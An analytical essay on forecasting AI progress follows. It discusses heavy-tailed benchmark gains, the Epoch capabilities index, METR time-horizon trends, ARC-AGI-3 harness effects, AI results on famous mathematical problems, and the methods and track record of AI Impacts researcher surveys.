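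Their model and METR's trend gave similar predictions until about July 2026 and diverged only after that. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in the year to October 2026, which is evidence against an early slowdown, although the estimate covers one company and uses a different index. S-curves could still describe progress correctly if another advance began before reasoning levelled off, and AI's help with research might be that advance.

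Ge and colleagues conclude that the outlook depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave that question to others. A base rate offers little help in answering it. The transformer appeared in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024. If such advances came at random, once every seven years on average, there would be a 35% chance of at least one in any three-year period. But a rate based on two events could easily be several times too high or too low. It also assumes that the search for the next breakthrough will go no faster than before, even though far more people now work on it, with the help of AI systems.

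## Whether measured AI gains are heavy-tailed

Two breakthroughs are too few to show how much AI gains vary in size, but researchers have also recorded thousands of smaller improvements in test scores. If the sizes of those improvements have a heavy tail, the average of past improvements will usually underestimate future ones, as it did for software costs and wars.

### Records in video games and AI tests

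In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked for a pattern in the size of record improvements. AI tests were hard to study directly because they use many different units and even the most popular had only about 15 improvements each. Erdil and Sevilla therefore started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Every result is a time, and a public website stores the records. The data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories.

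Improvements became smaller as records accumulated. If R(t) is the t-th record time in a category, their model is

ln(ln(R(t)/R(t+1))) = a + b × ln(t) + error

The typical improvement, as a fraction of the record, is therefore proportional to t^b. The average b was −0.93, so the typical improvement after 100 records is about 12% of its size after ten. This power law describes how the typical improvement shrinks, not how widely improvements vary around it, so it doesn't imply a power-law tail.

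In this random-effects model, each category has its own a and b, drawn from bell curves shared by all the categories. The estimates for a category with few records therefore also use data from the others.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the 1,481 later improvements. Compared with a forecast that the record would never change, the model cut the average error from 0.77% to 0.59%. A measure that gives more weight to large errors fell only from 3.33% to 3.20%, because most of that error came from a few very large improvements that every method predicted badly. A few categories also switched suddenly to faster progress, but there were too few such breaks to model.

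Erdil and Sevilla then applied the same approach to AI tests, using results up to November 2021. They fitted it to 254 tests, leaving out the latest improvement in each, and then predicted those improvements. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 10.8%, so they couldn't determine the exact pattern from the data. The average b was −0.57, so gains shrank much more slowly than in speedrunning. They concluded that AI was still far from the best possible scores on these tests.

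Their model also implies how often sudden large gains occur. On a natural-log scale, actual improvements varied around the predicted size roughly as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 1 in 44 improvements should therefore be more than e² (about 7.4) times the predicted size, and about 2% of the model's errors were that large. Erdil and Sevilla describe this as a gain of more than an order of magnitude once in fifty improvements, but under the same bell curve only about 1 in 94 would be more than ten times the predicted size.

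These gains are lognormal, so their tail is heavy, but only fairly mildly. The mean is 1.6 times the median, and the top 1% of gains make up about 9% of the total, compared with 46% under a power law with an exponent of 1.2. The average of a sample that missed all of the top 1% would be only about 8% below the true mean.

The data can't rule out a heavier tail further out. Under the lognormal, the odds of a gain 100 times the predicted size are about 1 in 500,000. If the tail beyond 7.4 times the predicted size were instead a power law with an exponent of 2, the odds would be about 1 in 8,000. The fit used fewer than 1,000 improvements, so the data would probably include no such gain under either distribution.

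A more serious limitation is that the model predicts the size of the next record on an AI test but not its date. If developers set records twice as often, annual progress can speed up even though each record follows the same pattern. Erdil and Sevilla also found that the waits between records were constant or grew slowly, both in speedrunning and in AI. This shows that AI research is not like drawing repeatedly from a fixed distribution, where the wait for each new record would grow by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

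### How the scale creates or hides jumps

Erdil and Sevilla measured gains on AI tests in log-odds. A score of p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, rises without limit as the score approaches 100%, and falls without limit as it approaches 0%. Using this scale can change which gains look large.

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 2.4 |
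| 50% to 59% | 9 | 0.4 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 2.4 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

If a system's log-odds of success rise by one each year, its score might go from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Someone who watched only the percentages would see progress speed up from three points a year to 23 and then slow down, although the log-odds rose at a constant rate. Near 100%, a large proportional reduction in errors may barely raise the score.

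An index that combines many tests avoids the ceiling, because harder tests can take over as systems master the easier ones. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, for example, assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a measures how sharply a question separates strong systems from weak ones. Fitting this to many systems and questions at once puts them all on one scale. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

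Those numbers have no natural unit. The essay *General capability* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The choice of scale can determine whether gains have a heavy tail. If practical ability grows exponentially with an index, thin-tailed gains in the index can become power-law multiples of ability. Whether gains are heavy-tailed has a definite answer only for a unit that matters in itself, such as money or working time.

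### The speed-up of 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI tested whether progress on its Capabilities Index had changed pace. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had the highest score at the time of their release. The researchers fitted one straight line to these 17 scores, then two lines that met at a break. They tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

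Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used standard measures that penalize the extra parameters. Two lines still scored better, both on the original data and in 80–90% of 2,000 trials with resampled data, depending on the measure. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for faster progress is fairly strong, but the date is uncertain. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, and its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

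In the April 2026 analysis that linked the acceleration to reasoning models, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on the three measures that sped up. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

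The one-off jump was small by historical standards. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was about five months ahead of the trend when it was released in December 2024. The largest step in Epoch AI's data came in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 beat the previous best model by 8.7 points. That put it about 11 months ahead, although scores from that period have wide margins of error. Neither gain is close to AI Impacts' ten-year standard, which is hard to meet in a field that moves so fast.

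The index gains don't look heavy-tailed either. The 16 steps between record scores had a mean of 3.1 points and a median of 2.4, and the largest made up 17% of the total. Sixteen steps are far too few to show that a tail is thin. Still, anyone extending the old line would have made their largest error by missing the change in slope. Two years at 15.5 points a year instead of 8.3 adds 14 points, more than any single step.

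With so few models, researchers can rarely distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data behind METR's estimate for Anthropic and found that they fit a jump at the release of Claude Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this fit, there is still a lasting acceleration, but it is smaller than a doubling.

### What a small change in pace does to time horizons

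A time horizon has a more natural unit than an index because it is a length of working time. To measure it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each AI system on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

If the horizon starts at five hours, its level a year or two later depends greatly on how long it takes to double.

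| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3 months | 4 | 80 hours | 1,280 hours |

After one year, the fast case is 40 hours above the middle case and the slow case is 24 hours below it, even though the fast case is closer to the middle in doublings per year. Moderate uncertainty about the pace therefore implies large uncertainty about the level, especially above the central estimate.

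Estimates of the pace have varied by at least this much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and noted that progress in 2025 had included no very large jumps. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using a larger set of tasks also changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A five-hour time horizon would grow to 51 hours in a year at the first rate and 86 hours at the second.

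### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra shows the problem in practice. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the longest measured horizon in mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

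Reaching 24 hours in one year implies a doubling time of 5.3 months, and reaching 40 hours implies four months. The forecast thus gave little weight to a three-month doubling time. If the upper half of Cotra's distribution was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave about a 2% chance of reaching 80 hours and about a 1% chance of reaching 100.

Within weeks, METR estimated that the new Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Taken literally, this was more than double the horizon of Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from almost no progress to a 13-fold gain. METR had only 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so too few hard tasks were left to show the limit of its ability.

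Cotra concluded in March that the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR published new results in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, this update used longer tasks, and recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is close to the top of Cotra's original 20th-to-80th percentile range. The January forecast was too low, but not extraordinarily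 so, and the March revision may have overcorrected. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks had changed in between.

A steady 3.6-month doubling time would turn five hours into 50 in a year. The November result therefore fits a fast exponential trend about as well as it fits a series of jumps.

### How reliable the time-horizon scale is

Equal proportional increases in task length may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although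 both are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Some of the growth in that period reflects the measurement scale rather than ability. But the scale can't explain why growth sped up afterwards, when each further doubling was harder.

The gap between two models also depends on the required success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of each other in November 2025. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5 was slightly behind, with a horizon of 27 minutes compared with 32.

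The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Modelling choices matter more once systems can solve most of the tasks.

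Results on tidy test tasks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Even if the trend is right for METR's tasks, it may not hold for other work.

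### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

One of the most abrupt rises in AI scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI system must work out the rules and goals itself. People can solve all of them. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading AI system scored below 1% when the test launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities."

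The two scores come from different harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory and tools), so the gap between them is not a difference between models. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. The same change of harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% at a low reasoning effort.

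Some of the ability may have existed before Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, reached 99.95% with the company's own harness. Strands Agents was promoting its product, but the result suggests that much of the apparent gap between models came from how well their harnesses handled memory.

Even among scores from the standard harness, which step looks largest depends on the scale. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives another score, 1.5%. The table orders the systems by score and compares each with the one above it.

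| System | Official score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 28.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

Astra's step is the largest in percentage points, but in log-odds it is less than half the size of Opus 5's. A rise from 1.5% to 30.2% looks like a jump on either scale, but the test was only months old. Two scores near zero don't establish a trend, so nobody can say how many years of progress the rise represents.

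A threshold could explain much of the rise. ARC Prize observed that once the best systems understand how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people. A small improvement in working out the rules could then turn near-total failure into near-total success. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that current systems fail, so scores on new tests start near zero. A list of sudden rises on these tests would greatly overstate how often AI capability jumps.

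### Famous open problems in mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In November, AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

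Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the list's first 25 years. A forecaster who used that rate would have given about a 4% chance of a solution in any one year. But the rate reflected only the work of human mathematicians, so it couldn't show how close AI was to solving one. Forecasters also had no rising score to extrapolate, because a problem is either solved or unsolved.

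A few open problems have a numerical record of progress. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic steps. Mathematicians lowered the known upper limit on ω from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, but only to 2.371 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's claimed proof that ω is 2.25.

By AI Impacts' method, this jump equaled about 1,000 years of progress at the average pace since 1990, or 13 years at the average pace since 1969. It is substantial on either trend, but whether it counts as large depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The record can't go lower, because OpenAI also proved that no faster method exists.

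A steadily improving AI system could make no progress on a mathematical problem for years and then solve it outright, so a jump in a mathematical record does not necessarily reflect a jump in AI ability. Several solutions within a few months could result from either a jump in ability or steady growth past the level that such problems require. To tell these apart, a forecaster would need a measure of mathematical ability that rose in the years before the solutions and extended to open problems. The nearest candidate is Epoch AI's mathematics index, whose growth had already sped up by April 2026. Its questions range from competition to research level, but all have known answers, so it couldn't measure how far AI was from solving a problem that no one had solved.

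## The record of surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers did not foresee the mathematical results of 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, according to *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

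A single miss, even of 28 years, could be bad luck. But AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so there are many other forecasts to compare it with.

### How the surveys produce a date

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

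*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, calculates its published dates from curves fitted to respondents' answers, not simply by taking the median answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give its chance of being feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points, then take the mean probability across all respondents for each year. The published date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

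They use the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that stretches further toward late dates than early ones. Its far tail shrinks roughly exponentially, so it isn't heavy. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's points but usually not all three.

Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 18 years and leaves almost no chance of a wait longer than a century, which the respondent put at 10%. The fitting method hardly penalizes this error because it adds up squared differences in probability, and the difference between 90% and 100% contributes only 0.01.

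Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found cases in the 2023 data where the fitted curve did not match the respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Badly fitted curves always missed the early (10%) or late (90%) point, never the 50% point. Most fits were acceptable, and the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points.

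### What averaging does to the tails

The way of combining the curves matters far more. Suppose five respondents give these chances for a milestone:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 60% | 90% | 31% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 10% | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

Averaging the probabilities gives a much higher chance of an early date than taking the median does, because of D and E. It also gives a higher chance of a very late date, because of A. Adamczewski found that averaging widened both tails for every milestone compared.

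The mean of the 2023 curves for the automation of all occupations has a very long late tail. It reaches 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents still gave full automation little chance centuries from now. Averaging years instead of probabilities would be useless, because a few enormous answers would determine the mean, as in any sample from a very heavy-tailed distribution. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

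Adamczewski prefers the median, and also merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the two questions accounts for much of the change in the middle date. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. The mean has a clear advantage for anyone worried about sudden advances, because it still counts a minority who expect one soon. Neither the median nor the mean shows how much the respondents disagree. On the merged question, a quarter gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

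### Dates for human-level AI since 2012

In 2012 and 2013, before the AI Impacts surveys, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled 170 people, mostly conference participants and members of a Greek AI association. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median year was 2050.

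AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

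A different team ran a similar survey in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2060 for researchers contacted for the first time, which suggests that opinion had hardly changed. But the team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but researchers from those venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift.

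Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved little, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers had mostly changed their minds about the distant part of the forecast, where they had the least evidence.

### How much the wording matters

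The gap between the two columns of the table is larger than any change from one survey to the next. Respondents in 2023 put machines doing every occupation 69 years after machines doing every task, and in 2022 the gap was 104 years. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question was only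 about whether the machines could be built.

Forecasts for the same capability also differ depending on whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, respondents who chose the years themselves put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 lies between the two. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that they don't know which form of the question is more accurate.

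Other writers usually quote only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either question. One gave both dates, and the other six gave only the date for tasks. Readers who know the survey from such citations would think that researchers expected full automation much sooner than many of their answers implied.

These effects make any single forecast date unreliable, but they distort comparisons over time less. AI Impacts used the same mix of question wordings in 2022 and 2023, and respondents in 2023 forecast earlier dates for both tasks and occupations. Even the wording that produced the later of the two 2023 forecasts gave 34 years, compared with about 37 years for the combined 2022 forecast.

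### Milestones that can now be scored

It is too early to score the HLMI forecasts, but the surveys also asked about narrower tasks. The table gives the combined median forecast for some tasks that AI has since achieved or whose forecast date has passed. "Fine-tuning" a language model means training an existing model further.

| Milestone | Median forecast (survey) | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
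| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023), 2054 (2024) | Done in 2026 | 24 to 28 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | About 2050 (2016) | Done in 2025 | About 25 years early |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 (2023) | Done by 2026 | About 19 years early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Done by 2023 | About 3 years early |
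| Build a payment website, or fine-tune a language model, unaided | By 2028 (2023) | Done by 2026 | On time or early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016) | Done by about 2023 | On time |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 (2016) | Done in 2019 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | About 2022 (2016) | Not done by late 2023 | Late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | About 2023 (2016) | Not done by late 2023 | Late |

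Some of these verdicts are judgment calls, because few of the tasks had a formal test. The poker entry is based on Pluribus, which beat top professionals at six-player games in 2019 but never entered the World Series. The Putnam entry is based on DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best student scored 90. On publishable theorems, Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that research-level proofs now come far faster and more cheaply than seemed plausible a few years ago.

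The table exaggerates how often researchers' forecasts were too slow. A milestone forecast for 2050 can't be late yet, so the only long-range forecasts that can be scored in 2026 are those whose milestones came early, which all look too slow. The five milestones from 2016 with forecast dates in or before 2026 are a fairer test. One came early, two came roughly on time and two came late. That small selection gives no sign of a general bias toward slow forecasts over periods of up to ten years.

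Researchers came to think that the 2016 forecasts were too early. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys. Some of this shift may be due to the survey design. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list whether or not machines could already do it, and respondents, who answered in years from now, couldn't name a past date. In 2023, for example, the combined forecast still put winning the World Series of Poker in the future.

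For the long-range forecasts, a fairer comparison starts from everything that the 2023 respondents thought was far away. They put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years off:

- deriving the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper (12)
- wiring a new house (17)
- researching and writing such a paper (19)
- proving publishable theorems (22)
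- solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27)

AI had done both of the mathematical tasks within about three years. The two count as little more than one surprise, since a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can also prove publishable theorems. If each had a 5% chance of happening that soon, treating them as independent would put the chance of both at 1 in 400, which is far too low. It was still a large surprise, though in a single field.

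### The 2054 forecast

AI Impacts did not publish the report on the 2024 survey until September 2026, the month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The survey's forecast may have been off by slightly more than 28 years, because the survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Solving a Millennium Prize problem may therefore have become feasible some months before AI did it.

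The 2054 date was also about four years later than the 2023 survey's, although Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Each task in the 2023 survey drew only about 250 answers, so the shift could easily be noise. But respondents as a group clearly hadn't taken the Olympiad result as a sign that open problems would soon be solved.

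Even a forecast based on the base rate would have been more accurate than the researchers' forecast. At the human pace of one Millennium Prize problem in 25 years, the median wait for another is about 17 years, which gives 2041 or 2042. Researchers expected AI to take longer than people had, so their error didn't come from relying on the human record. Their expectation was reasonable for a technology that had never solved such a problem.

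Respondents whose median was 2054 could still have given 2026 a small chance. The 2023 forecast for HLMI had a median 24 years away and a 10% chance within about four years. If the answers about mathematics were spread out in the same way, the 2024 respondents gave roughly a 10% chance by the end of 2029 and a few percent by September 2026. In a survey that covers dozens of tasks, events that unlikely should happen now and then. The result is strong evidence against the 2054 forecast, but it doesn't prove by itself that the respondents were badly calibrated.

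*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed another group of experts, who were less pessimistic by late 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That condition was easier to meet because substantial help counted, and the panel had another year of evidence, including the Olympiad gold.

### Anchoring on the past pace

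Researchers may have expected future progress to resemble what they had seen while working in their area. AI Impacts asked them what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they entered it. Extending each answer at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked directly. But 60% of them said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said the first half, so a constant rate leaves out the acceleration most of them reported.

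The match could be a coincidence. Respondents asked about occupations gave a date 93 years away, and no extrapolation of the progress they reported would produce that date. The surveys record people's predictions but not how they made them, so the evidence for anchoring is indirect.

Acceleration can't account for most of the 2054 error. The respondents expected a wait of about 30 years, and the actual wait was less than two. If progress had gone twice as fast as they assumed, the wait would still have been 15 years. Speed alone would explain the difference only if progress toward such a proof had been about 17 times as fast as expected. The respondents more likely misjudged how far AI had to go. Todd, who gave only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. If many respondents thought the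 same, they were wrong about how capable AI had to be to find such a proof, and a better estimate of the trend would have helped them only a little.

### Framing and forecasting skill

Framing effects can move the HLMI date by decades, but they are too small to make the mathematical forecast accurate. For HLMI, the question form that produced earlier dates shortened the combined wait from 24 years to 17. The same proportional reduction would move the mathematical forecast only from 2054 to about 2046.

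Researchers also have little training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the other forces that affect progress. The survey takes about 15 minutes. AI Impacts offered $50 for completing the 2023 survey, with no bonus for accuracy. Each person answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, assigned at random, so a computer vision specialist might have had to predict when a machine would prove a theorem. Grace also concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group as a whole could still do well.

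Lack of skill explains scattered answers better than it explains a shared error. The errors in thousands of unskilled but independent guesses should partly cancel out. When the median forecast is decades off, most respondents must have made the same mistake, perhaps because they had all seen the same evidence.

### Who responds

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 answered any questions, so the sample could differ from the field as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That would make the forecast dates too early, whereas the forecasts for mathematics were too late.

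AI Impacts defends its response rate by noting that a survey of similar size in 2025 got 4%, and that an analysis of 199 surveys implies a rate of about 10% for one sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, and 96% of those shown a typical question answered it, so few can have dropped out because they disliked the subject.

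Much of this defence concerns a different result, the median 5% chance that respondents gave to human extinction or a similar disaster. AI Impacts shows that the figure is the same among respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence that the figure isn't due to worried researchers, but it doesn't test whether the forecast dates are representative.

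Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If they made up two-fifths of the people contacted, correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date less than a year earlier.

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, so its survey will miss some of the people with the most recent evidence if company researchers publish less or cannot discuss unreleased models. Demographic data can't reveal this gap, which may matter more than demographic differences. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the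 leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how much the gap would change the survey's median.

### What a shifting median can show

The 13-year shift in a single year could mean that the earlier forecast was biased, but it could also be the right response to important news. Bias would show up as revisions that an observer could have predicted. For example, if forecasters move their dates earlier every time they are asked, they should have made a larger revision the first time.

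Up to 2023, the direction of earlier changes in AI researchers' forecasts did not predict the direction of the next one. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier by 2023. Among people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, the HLMI date became 14 years later. The date for automating all occupations became 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023.

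A median date can also move without any change of mind. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thinks that HLMI has the same small chance of arriving every year, with a median wait of 45 years. If it hasn't arrived by 2022, the median wait is still 45 years, so the date moves from 2061 to 2067. By that standard, researchers had become a little more optimistic by the 2022 survey, because their median date had stayed near 2060. Comparing forecasts of the probability of HLMI by one fixed year avoids this problem. If the forecasts are unbiased, changes in that probability should average zero.

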